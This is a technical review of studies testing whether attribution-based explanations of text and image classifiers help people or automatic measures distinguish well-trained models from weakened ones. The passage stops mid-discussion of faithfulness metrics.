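Training on a restricted set of topics can teach a model to associate a word with the wrong class, however long training continues. Suppose "graph" occurs in 2 percent of Computation and Language abstracts and 4 percent of Dynamical Systems abstracts, but in 10 percent of all computer science abstracts and 6 percent of all mathematics abstracts. The narrow model would learn to treat the word as evidence for mathematics, while the well-trained model would learn to treat it as evidence for computer science. Other useful words may be almost absent from the narrow training set. Quantum Physics abstracts are unlikely to mention galaxies, so they provide hardly any direct evidence that "galaxy" is a physics word.

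This gives an explanation method more to reveal than a slight difference in weights, but the result may not look strange. In the comparison task, both models had given the abstract the same class. If both correctly labelled an abstract as mathematics and the narrow model's evidence was "graph", even an expert would find that reasonable. The fault would be easier to see in an abstract with none of the subject vocabulary the narrow model had learned, because the model might have to rely on words with little connection to the subject.

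Judging the evidence in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup test required no subtle distinctions, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. In this test, visibly bad evidence was not associated with lower accuracy on familiar data.

### Other differences between the reviews and the abstracts

The higher scores for LRP (N) and DeepLIFT (N) on correctly classified abstracts might suggest that narrow training is easier to detect than underfitting, but the study cannot establish this because the two datasets differed in many other ways.

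| | Amazon reviews | ArXiv abstracts | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Crowd workers | Graduates and postgraduate students in related subjects | Experts may notice poor evidence that lay readers miss |
| Answers per question | 3 | 1 | Scores on the abstracts vary more by chance |
| Classes | 2 | 3 | A fragment may fit the wrong class in more ways |
| Difficulty | Many reviews mix praise and complaint | Keywords are often enough | Three fragments may show more of the basis for a decision about an abstract |
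| Errors, well-trained and weakened model | About 10% and 19% | About 6% and 15% | The weakened ArXiv model makes 2.5 times as many errors, the Amazon one 1.9 times |

The two tests were less closely matched than their equal drop of 0.09 in macro F1 suggests. Nine more errors per hundred texts is a proportionally larger increase for a model that originally made six than for one that originally made ten.

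### Do accuracy and explanation quality rise together?

If more accurate models reliably used better evidence, a null result would point to the explanation method or the participants. Jia, Frank and colleagues tested whether they do, using image classifiers, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They used seven neural networks, four explanation methods and two datasets, one of birds in 200 categories and one of photographs that may contain kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts had marked the trees in the kahikatea photographs, and the researchers used a box around each bird in the other dataset. They measured explanation quality as the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so chance gives 0.5.

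More accurate networks tended to have better explanations. The eight correlations between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees. With only seven networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only one did. Some less accurate networks also scored clearly higher for explanation quality than more accurate ones. With Guided Grad-CAM on the birds, SqueezeNet scored 0.678 and VGG-11 only 0.526, although SqueezeNet was 61 percent accurate and VGG-11 was 72 percent accurate. That accuracy gap is slightly larger than the one in the 2019 study.

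Jia and colleagues also tracked each network through 50 epochs. Accuracy and explanation quality were positively correlated in every case, from 0.21 to 0.97 for the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 for the trees. This is the closest evidence to a one-epoch comparison, and it suggests that stopping early usually makes explanations worse. But any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated over time, so a high correlation does not mean one can substitute for the other.

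The researchers then tested whether explanation quality helps to choose a model. They trained each network on 20 percent of the kahikatea images, which gave 50 candidates, one from each epoch. They gave each candidate the score

α × accuracy + (1 − α) × explanation quality

on a small validation set, picked the candidate with the highest score and measured its accuracy on the remaining images. With α = 0, which uses explanation quality alone, the chosen model was less accurate than with α = 1, which uses accuracy alone, for six of the seven networks. For Inception-V3 the figures were 76.9 and 82.2 percent. Combining the two measures helped six networks, but even with the best α for each, the gain was always under one percentage point, or about three of the 374 test images. Explanation quality carried some information about which model was better, but much less than a small labelled sample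 did.

The relationship also looks weak for text. Atanasova and colleagues compared attributions from a CNN, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and BERT with the words that people had marked as important. BERT was the most accurate, and its attributions agreed best with people. But the CNN's attributions agreed with people better than the LSTM's, even on a task where the CNN had the lower F1 score (0.77 against 0.79), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models whose explanations did well on faithfulness did not always agree well with people.

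The words people mark as evidence are not always the words that help a classifier most. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that how much information these words carried about the class did not predict whether training a model to use them would improve its classifications. A model can also score well while relying on a word that gives away the correct label. Dhayalkar added such a word to about 80 percent of the training examples. The share of attribution on that word peaked around epoch 3, when accuracy on normal texts was still 84 to 90 percent.

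Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, changed the evidence on purpose. They trained classifiers to minimise

*w*₁*L* + *w*₂*R*, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

where *L* is the usual classification loss. *R* falls when the model finds more support for the correct class in the words that people marked than in random words from the same text. By varying the weights, the researchers obtained a range of models and could choose how much accuracy to give up for more human-like evidence. They measured plausibility by how highly LIME ranked the marked words, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

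On a dataset of hate speech, the chosen version of DistilBERT lost 0.80 percentage points in accuracy and gained 1.11 points in plausibility. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 9.35 points in accuracy and gained 6.96 points in plausibility. Its accuracy fell by about as much as the gap between the models in the 2019 study, but its evidence looked more like the evidence a person would use than it had before. Someone asked which of the two word-count classifiers was more reasonable would have good reason to pick the less accurate one.

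That case is extreme because the researchers gave the usual loss only 0.2 percent of the total weight. They also did not show the explanations to new participants. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the chosen models had more plausible evidence than the originals. Accuracy fell in four and rose slightly in the other five.

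## Can people judge a model from its explanations?

Even if the weaker model uses visibly worse evidence and the explanations show it, people may not notice. The best evidence for this comes from two experiments with images. Most of their participants had some experience with machine learning, so they should have had an advantage over the crowd workers who compared the Amazon models. The best evidence against it is a study of text classifiers in which crowd workers judged the parts of a model well enough to help improve it.

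### An explanation that gives away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, trained two networks to detect a train or bus in a photograph. They trained one on correctly labelled images. For the other, they filled the "train or bus" class with photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. In 12, they chose which model was more likely to classify a particular image correctly, and in the other three, they chose which one a company should use at a station.

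The researchers divided 42 people at random into seven groups of about six. One group saw no explanations. Each of the other groups saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) or an "oracle", either with the 32 examples only or with the questions too. The oracle maps were fake explanations that the researchers drew by simple rules. When a model detected a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle if the image contained one. When it did not, its map highlighted some other object. When the models agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map. The difference between the two maps always indicated which model was the better choice for that image.

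People who saw no explanations answered 67.8 percent of the questions correctly. The table shows each other group's accuracy and the p-value for its difference from 67.8 percent.

| Heat map | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% (p = 0.074) | 48.9% (p = 0.010) |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% (p = 0.906) | 66.7% (p = 0.875) |
| Oracle | 72.2% (p = 0.518) | 75.6% (p = 0.249) |

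With six comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, to count as significant. None of the six was, so the study found no reliable benefit from any explanation, including the oracle. The p-value for the apparent harm from showing SmoothGrad with the questions was just above the threshold.

The groups were too small to show that the oracle was useless. The percentages correspond to 61 correct answers out of 90 without explanations and 68 out of 90 with the oracle throughout. Even if the 90 answers in each group were independent, the study would have needed the oracle to raise accuracy by about 21 percentage points for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. But each person gave 15 of the answers, so the uncertainty is probably larger. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could not reveal small improvements.

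A more telling result is that people with the oracle still answered 22 questions wrongly. Up to 18 of those errors could have been on the general questions about the station, which had no map showing the answer, so the overall figure may understate how well the maps worked. But participants also interpreted the oracle's maps in very different ways. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six who saw no explanations.

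Explanations may also distract people from better clues. Seven of the 18 people who saw heat maps only with the examples said they compared new images with similar examples, but only one of the 18 who also had maps with the questions said so. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Five of the six people without explanations noticed that "no train or bus" predictions tended to stay the same. Only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did, and one of them thought the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

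A larger experiment also found that correct explanations help only some people. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 participants and invented a classifier that sorted line graphs into two classes by a feature at a known position. A correct explanation highlighted exactly that feature. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answer on 20 more without feedback. The highlight overlapped the feature's position by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on which of four groups the participant was in.

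Participants predicted less accurately with highlights at 70 and 55 percent than at 100 percent. They did no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well above chance, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. Two explanation methods could therefore differ in faithfulness and still get the same score from people. These results may not carry over to text, because the graphs had no meaning for the participants, whereas readers of a product review already know what "disappointing" implies.

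### Two controls missing in 2019

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared their methods only with random words and phrases. An oracle condition would have shown how well people can do the comparison task when the explanations clearly favour one model. For example, the researchers could have invented lists that gave "perfect" and "works great" as the well-trained model's evidence for a positive rating, and "the" and "of it" as the weakened model's evidence.

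Such a control would help explain the near-zero scores. The earlier formula for the expected score was *a* × *b* × *c*. An oracle makes *a* (better evidence) and *b* (a method that shows it) equal to 1, so the score measures only *c*, how often people notice. If people had scored 0.9 with the oracle, Grad-CAM-Text's 0.07 on the Amazon reviews would imply an *a* × *b* of only about 0.08, and the problem would lie in the models or the method. If they had scored 0.2, *a* × *b* would be about 0.35, and the participants would be a large part of the problem. Because people may miss differences subtler than the oracle's obvious ones, its score gives only an upper limit on *c*.

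A condition without explanations measures how well people can judge a model from everything else they see. In Im and colleagues' study, participants could learn a lot this way. One participant counted the errors in the 32 examples, and the rates they reported correspond to 15 mistakes for one model and 7 for the other. An engineer choosing a model also has its predictions, so an explanation method is useful to her only if it adds to what she can learn from them.

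The 2019 comparison task would have needed changes for this control to work, because the two options would have looked identical without explanations. The researchers could have shown each participant several texts with both models' predictions, and added explanations for only half the participants. In their third task, where workers mostly followed the predicted class, they could have left out the explanations without changing anything else.

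A group shown random explanations can't replace a group shown none, because random explanations can mislead people. In the image experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people shown heat maps unrelated to the classifier were worse at predicting its decisions than people shown no explanations. A method can therefore beat a random baseline and still be no better than showing no explanation.

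### People prefer to judge by predictions

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), participants mostly judged models by their predictions. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale, and gave a reason.

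The researchers tested a normal model, which could recognise ten dog breeds, and four faulty conditions. They reset the final layer of one network to random values, trained another on random labels, and showed the normal model breeds it had never seen. For the fourth, they trained a network on images that gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, so that it could learn the background instead of the dog.

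Participants clearly rejected the first three models, and overwhelmingly gave the wrong predictions as their reason. The random-label model, for instance, received a median rating of 1 or 2 with all three explanation methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely mainly on predictions. But participants had little reason to consult the heat maps for these three models, because wrong predictions, such as calling a pug a Saint Bernard, already showed that the models were not ready for sale.

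The model that relied on backgrounds is a better test because its predictions were presumably mostly right, since the researchers showed it images with the same backgrounds as in training. The mean ratings depended strongly on the explanation method.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

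With two of the methods, participants rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the actual one, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. If participants had only been reacting to the pasted backgrounds, the faulty model's ratings should have been lower with all three methods. People therefore seem to have used the heat maps when the predictions revealed little about the fault and the explanation method showed it clearly enough.

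This is closer to the 2019 comparison task, in which both models also gave the same answers. It is still easier, because a highlighted canyon is more obviously wrong than anything the one-epoch model is likely to have used. Even so, some participants recommended the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like, and might rely less on predictions in a field where they couldn't check them.

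### What else affects people's judgments

The 2019 participants were biased toward longer lists and against awkwardly cut fragments. An experimenter can easily reduce both biases by showing the same number of fragments for each model and never letting a fragment run past the end of a sentence.

People may not even realise that the highlights are about the model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of a system that detects fake reviews, most participants disliked highlighted words as explanations. One thought the highlighting "shows whether the review is good", and another wanted a note on why each word was relevant. A crowd worker in 2019 who made the same mistake would have chosen the list that best summed up the review, whichever model it came from.

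Many studies only ask people which explanation they like. In *CafGa* (2025), for instance, experts chose the most helpful of three attributions for each text. Such choices cannot show whether the model is any good. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) treat human approval as only one part of an explanation's quality. They collected five human judgments on each of 1,050 explanations, but their system for filtering out bad explanations also uses automatic measures of faithfulness and stability.

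### Judging the parts of a text classifier

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) gave people a view of the whole model. Its CNNs had only 30 filters and a single output layer, so the output weights showed which class each filter supported. For each filter, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases that max pooling had selected from the training texts, with larger type for phrases that produced higher values.

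In the first experiment, the researchers used very small training sets so that some filters would be poor. They trained one set of networks on 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp, labelled positive or negative, and another on 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories. Ten crowd workers saw each word cloud and said which class it fitted, if any. For the Yelp filters, the researchers scored each answer from −2 to 2 by how well it matched the class the network used the filter for. They then ranked the filters by average score, disabled ten or twenty at a time, and retrained the output layer. They repeated this with three seeds and averaged the results.

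| Filters disabled | Macro F1, Yelp | Macro F1, Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten highest-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten lowest-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| All but the ten highest-rated | 0.705 | 0.754 |
| All but the ten lowest-rated | 0.599 | 0.556 |

On both datasets, the ratings tracked how useful the filters were. Disabling the highest-rated filters reduced performance the most, and the networks kept much more of their performance with only the ten best-rated filters than with only the ten worst. Removing the lowest-rated filters produced a small gain on Yelp, but this is well within the variation between runs, so it does not show that people improved the model.

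The result did not hold for LSTMs. On Yelp, disabling an LSTM's ten highest-rated features lowered macro F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspect that their word clouds, which had to take a different form for these networks, did not accurately show what activated the features. If so, people's ratings were of little use because the explanations were poor.

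### Training data that differ from the test data

A later experiment in the same study is closer to the narrow ArXiv model. The researchers trained networks on one kind of text and tested them on others. They then disabled the filters that most workers had assigned either to no class or to a different class than the network had, and tested the networks again.

They first trained the networks on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and tested them on the religious web pages from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled an average of 14 of the 30 filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as Keith and Schneider. Like LIME's users, the workers could easily spot evidence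 unrelated to the subject.

The other networks learned sentiment from Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. Here the researchers disabled only six filters based on the answers. One of these responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in favourable reviews but do not express an opinion. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues say the gains were small because most of the filters were already relevant to the task.

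The clothing networks are the better comparison for the weakened models of 2019. They were trained on a narrow range of products, without obvious giveaways like the posters' names, and the crowd workers rejected few of their filters. Yet their macro F1 was 17 points lower on music than on clothes. The newsgroup networks had more than twice as many rejected filters, but their score fell by only 12 points on the web pages. Two tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that the number of filters people reject poorly predicts how badly a model will do on new material.

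People also missed faults that were mixed with relevant evidence. In an experiment on gender bias, workers judged filters from networks that detected abusive posts. Many filters responded to phrases that combined abuse with words for women, and the workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. One measure of bias was how far the false alarm rates for posts about men and about women differed from the overall rate. It rose from 0.232 to 0.303 after the researchers disabled the filters the workers had rejected, but fell to 0.205 when a single annotator instead followed a strict rule to disable every filter that involved gender words. In a network that distinguished surgeons from nurses, using the workers' answers reduced the bias from 0.250 to 0.163, but the strict rule reduced it further, to 0.118.

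### One text or the whole model

The word clouds succeeded where the 2019 comparisons had failed, although the researchers collected no more answers. For the word clouds, ten workers judged each of 30 filters, giving 300 answers per network. In 2019, three workers judged each of 100 reviews, giving 300 answers per explanation method.

One difference is the evidence people see. A word cloud combines phrases from the whole training set, so a filter that responds mainly to names immediately looks odd. In a single review, the same filter might select one name, which a reader could dismiss as an accident. The networks trained on 100 or 500 examples probably also had many more bad filters than a network trained on a single pass through 100,000 reviews.

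The workers also had a simpler question. They only had to say which class a group of phrases fitted, much like the second task of 2019, in which people did well with several methods. The researchers then compared the answers with the output weights by computer. In the 2019 comparison task, people had to decide which of two lists was more reasonable, using any standard they liked.

FIND therefore shows that people can judge a text classifier's evidence, but nobody in the study had to choose between two models. The next experiment could have workers judge word clouds from both Amazon models to see whether the well-trained one scores higher. Each of these models has 150 filters, so the experiment would need about five times as many answers per model as in FIND. Each also has an extra layer before the output, so the researchers would first have to estimate which class each filter supports. If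 the two models' clouds scored about the same, the one-epoch model's evidence probably does not look worse, and showing people more texts would not help.

### Language models as participants

Some researchers now use language models in place of people to make such experiments cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) tested whether explanations help GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemini 1.5 predict a classifier's output. It cites evidence that such tests tend to agree with human studies, but presents them as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for.

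In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with simulated participants based on GPT-4o. They found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from accurately imitating the human participants. Their task was about writing style, not explanations, and GPT-4o is well behind the best models of 2026. But a more capable model would not necessarily be a better stand-in for a crowd worker, because it might notice faults that most people miss.

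Repeating the test with a strong language model as the judge could be useful. If the language model could reliably pick the well-trained classifier from the lists that participants saw in 2019, the lists must have contained enough information, and the participants missed it. If it also failed, the participants' failure would more likely be due to the explanation methods or the similarity of the two classifiers. The experimenter would have to include the random baselines again and hide anything else that might identify the better classifier, such as the number of fragments.

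## Do attributions separate good models from weak ones without human judges?

People can use explanations to tell two models apart only if the explanations differ. A computer can check this without human judges by measuring how much the two models' attributions agree on the same texts. The comparison needs a control, because attributions from equally good models also differ somewhat. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran this check on pretrained classifiers, using a pair of models that differed only in seed as the control. Only one of their four explanation methods clearly separated a trained model from one whose final layers were untrained.

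### Comparing two lists of words

For each text, Zafar and colleagues ranked the tokens by attribution and kept the top quarter. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap of two models' lists *A* and *B*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In one of their examples, two good models with different seeds both rated a sentence about a suspense film positive. One model's top tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The other's were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn", "def" and "tly" (the encoder splits "deftly" in two). The lists share two of their ten distinct tokens, so the overlap is 2/10, or 20 percent.

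The measure is stricter than a count of shared tokens. Two lists of equal length that share 80 percent of their tokens have an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent. If both lists were random, each token would have a 1 in 16 chance of being on both and a 7 in 16 chance of being on at least one, so the overlap would be about 14 percent.

### Two good models and one with an untrained head

The researchers used four datasets: sentences from financial news in three sentiment classes, single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB), and short biographies classified into 28 professions. They combined each dataset with four pretrained encoders: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They added a classification head to the encoder, consisting of two layers that turn its averaged output into class scores.

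For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers trained two models whose heads started from different seeds. These models were 82 to 95 percent accurate where the paper gives figures, and the two models in each pair agreed on 88 to 98 percent of their predictions. The researchers made the weak model by resetting the head of one of the good models to random values. They computed attributions for 1,000 test texts and, like Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, compared two models only on texts that both put in the same class.

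Three of the explanation methods use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. A word's gradient is a vector, and the researchers used its length as the attribution, which discards the sign. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the input, but the resulting rankings were mostly less faithful. The fourth method, SHAP, estimates a word's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the words to an empty text. The version they used does this with masked copies of the text, much as LIME does.

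| Method | Overlap of two good models (%) | Overlap of a good model and one with an untrained head (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 36 |

These averages over the 16 combinations show why the control matters. With Integrated Gradients, the explanations from the good model and the weak one overlap by 50 percent, but those from two good models trained with different seeds overlap by only 56 percent. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the missing training had changed half the explanation. A gap between a good model and a weak one is evidence that a method detects the difference in quality only if it exceeds the gap between seeds.

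Individual results varied more than the averages. With Integrated Gradients, the overlap in top tokens was more than 10 percentage points higher between the two good models than between the good and weak ones in 7 of the 16 combinations, so the attributions sometimes reflected the missing training. With plain gradients, this happened once. With SHAP, the difference was at least 25 points in 15 combinations. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, where the weak model almost always predicted the same class whatever words the researchers masked. In that case, SHAP's lists for the good and weak models overlapped by 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for the two good models. Using the top 10 percent of tokens instead of the top 25 percent gave similar results.

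### An untrained head on a pretrained encoder

The weak model in this test had a reset head, but its encoder kept everything it had learned from large amounts of text. The encoder may also have learned the task itself, because the researchers' tuning procedure included the option of training its last two layers along with the head.

The weak models' accuracy suggests that they often still separated positive sentences from negative ones. Because the two classes in SST2 are nearly balanced, a model with no information about sentiment should label about half the sentences correctly. The four models with reset heads labelled 21, 22, 30 and 80 percent correctly. The model at 21 percent still separated the classes but usually gave sentences the wrong label, so swapping its labels would make it 79 percent accurate. A random head can do this if the encoder already places positive and negative sentences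 far apart.

The design also favoured a high overlap between the good and weak models, since they shared exactly the same encoder. Two models with different seeds did not, if their last two layers had trained separately. This matters most for gradient methods. If *h* is the encoder's output and *y* the class score, the gradient for word *i* is

∂*y*/∂**x**ᵢ = (∂**h**/∂**x**ᵢ)ᵀ ∂*y*/∂**h**

Only the last factor depends on the head. A word that strongly affects the encoder's output in many directions will usually have a long gradient vector, whichever head is used.

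SHAP values, by contrast, have a sign. If a reset head has swapped the labels, words of praise become evidence for a negative rating, so the top of the list changes even though the model relies on the same words. Some of SHAP's 36-point difference may reflect swapped labels rather than missing knowledge. An engineer would hardly need explanations to detect such a swap, because the model would get four out of five sentences wrong.

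In some cases the comparison also rests on few texts. The trained profession classifiers were 86 percent accurate, and those with reset heads were at most 3 percent accurate. Two such models can agree only when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on at most about 17 percent of texts and probably on far fewer.

A cleaner test would also reset the encoder, as Zafar and colleagues suggest for future work. This would be easy with the networks of 2019, because resetting everything above their pretrained word vectors would remove all that the model had learned from reviews or abstracts. Telling a trained network from an untrained one is still an easy test, and a method that passes it might not distinguish one epoch of training from eight.

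### How different two good models can look

Explanations of equally accurate models can differ enough to change a reader's opinion. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French encoder CamemBERT 200 times on the same 8,000 French press articles, changing only the seed, to classify articles as news or opinion. They explained the models' predictions with a version of LRP. The 100 models with the most similar accuracy all scored between 95.0 and 95.7 percent. Attributions from different models in this group had an average correlation of 0.13 for one news item and 0.38 for another, compared with 1 for identical explanations.

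For a news item about a parliamentary motion, the explanations for two of the models trained with different seeds mostly highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. The explanation for a third highlighted "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three classified the item correctly. Many people would probably judge the third model more reasonable, though it was no better than the others. The correlations come from only two short texts and one explanation method, so the typical size of the effect is uncertain. But a test with a single pair of models, like those of 2019, cannot rule out chance differences of this kind.

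Researchers disagree about whether such variation is a fault in the explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list implementation invariance among the properties a method may have, meaning that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. Two models that agree on 88 to 98 percent of texts are not quite functionally equivalent, and may work differently. Zafar and colleagues point out that text is redundant. If a review contains three words of praise, one model may rely on two of them and another on the third, and faithful explanations of the two models would differ. Whatever the cause, a model-comparison test works only if the weak model stands out from the variation among good ones.

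Agreement between seeds is not enough to show that a method can separate good models from weak ones. Plain gradients gave two good models an overlap of 68 percent, the highest of the four methods, but did not distinguish the weak model. A method that always listed the longest words in a text would score 100 percent on agreement between seeds, but it would be useless because it would list the same words for every model.

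An explanation method can separate trained models from a weakened one even if its attributions vary considerably between seeds. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with four seeds and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Attention weights determine how much an encoder draws on each token when it processes the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, the six pairs of trained models had overlaps of 33 to 44 percent, far below those for plain gradients. All four overlaps with a model whose head was untrained were lower, at 16 to 27 percent. The highest of these four was with the model from the first listed seed. A shared encoder would explain this if Li and colleagues created the weakened model by resetting that model's head, as in the original test.

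Training can also make a model's explanations more stable. REGEX, a training method from Li and colleagues, makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input and pushes its attention toward the words with high attributions. It raised the average overlap between seeds from 36 to 49 percent and left the overlap with the untrained model at about 20 percent. The gap between good and weak models therefore grew from about 16 points to 30 with the same explanation method, probably partly because REGEX trains the attention weights that scaled attention uses to compute attributions.

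The 2019 networks are small enough to test in the same way. Someone could train five networks on the Amazon reviews for one epoch and another five until their validation loss settled, then measure the overlap for every pair. If pairs from the same group overlapped more than pairs from different groups, the explanation method would have detected the extra training. The pairs are not independent, since each network appears in nine of them, so a simple check is to divide the ten networks into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and see how often another division gives as large a difference. If none does, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. A program trained to detect subtler differences might find some that overlap would miss.

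### Words and positions that a method favours

Explanations of a good model and a weak one can also agree because the method tends to pick certain words or positions in any text. In one example from Zafar and colleagues, a trained model and one with an untrained head both rated a report about Nokia's falling share price negative. Their top eight tokens were the same, and included "down" but also a comma, a full stop and "friday".

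In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) studied such habits in isolation by training classifiers on data with nothing to learn. Each "text" was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, with ten seeds each, and recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first. The classifiers performed at chance, so no position or token deserved more credit than another, and over many texts each should have ranked first equally often.

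The attributions were not evenly spread. The researchers measured their distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients had a distance across positions of 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the beginning of the text. The distances for LIME were 0.23 on BERT and 0.07 on ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT was more even across positions but picked full stops more often than commas.

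The pattern depended on the model as well as the method. On sequences of varied punctuation marks, plain gradients favoured certain positions much more on BERT than on ModernBERT (0.44 against 0.05), but favoured certain marks more on ModernBERT (0.56 against 0.34). Patterns also differed between seeds of the same model by more than random noise could explain. Two models' explanations can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to what either learned from its training data.

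These biases were weaker when the models had something to learn. On a task of recognising statements about cause and effect, where both encoders reached F1 scores above 0.98, explanations from different seeds mostly pointed to the same sentence. BERT's explanations still leaned slightly toward the last of the three, even though the researchers had systematically varied the order of the sentences. An undertrained classifier falls between the models in these two experiments, and Kamp and colleagues call for more research on models that learn a task only partially. The method's own biases may have more influence when the evidence is weak, in which case the one-epoch model's lists would contain more stray punctuation and opening words.

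### Faithfulness scores for a model with an untrained head

An experimenter can also score each model's explanations for faithfulness, instead of comparing lists, and check whether the better model's explanations are more faithful. Zafar and colleagues measured what Nguyen called the switching point, which is the share of tokens they had to mask, most important first, before the predicted class changed. A lower figure means a more faithful ranking. The averages below leave out RoBERTa on IMDB, where the weak model hardly ever changed its prediction.

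| Order of masking | Trained model (%) | Model with untrained head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Plain gradient | 47.5 | 34.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 46.3 | 33.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| SHAP | 27.1 | 23.3 |

Every method looks more faithful on the weak model because that model's prediction changes sooner even when random tokens are masked (first row). Its classes are probably closer together, so almost any change to the text can change its prediction.

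Subtracting each method's figure from the one for random masking reverses the order. SHAP needs 35 points fewer than random masking on the trained models and 20 fewer on the weak ones, while plain gradients need 15 and 9 points fewer. This measure does show a difference between the trained and weak models. But dividing instead of subtracting removes most of that difference for plain gradients, which need 76 percent as many tokens as random masking on the trained models and 79 percent on the weak ones. There is no obvious reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

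A faithfulness score measures the explanation, so a score above the random baseline does not show that the model has learned anything. On nearly all the weak models, every method found words that changed the prediction faster than random ones did. This is reasonable if the rankings are faithful, because a model with a random head still computes its answer from the words, and some words affect the answer more than others.

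Kamp and colleagues also found that two other common measures of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, were close to zero for all six methods on their random data. This was correct, since the models had found no usable signal. But the measures did not show that plain gradients favoured certain tokens and positions much more than the other methods did.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness on unfamiliar texts

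While comprehensiveness measures how far masking the most important words lowers the probability of the predicted class, sufficiency measures how well that probability holds up when the experimenter keeps only those words and masks the rest. Several of these studies normalise both by the fall that results from masking the whole text. If *p* is the probability for the full text, *p*₀ for the empty one, *p*ₘ with the important words masked and *p*ₖ with only those words kept, then, as long as masking lowers the probability and *p*ₖ is at least *p*₀,

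comprehensiveness = (*p* − *p*ₘ) / (*p* − *p*₀)

sufficiency = (*p*ₖ − *p*₀) / (*p* − *p*₀)

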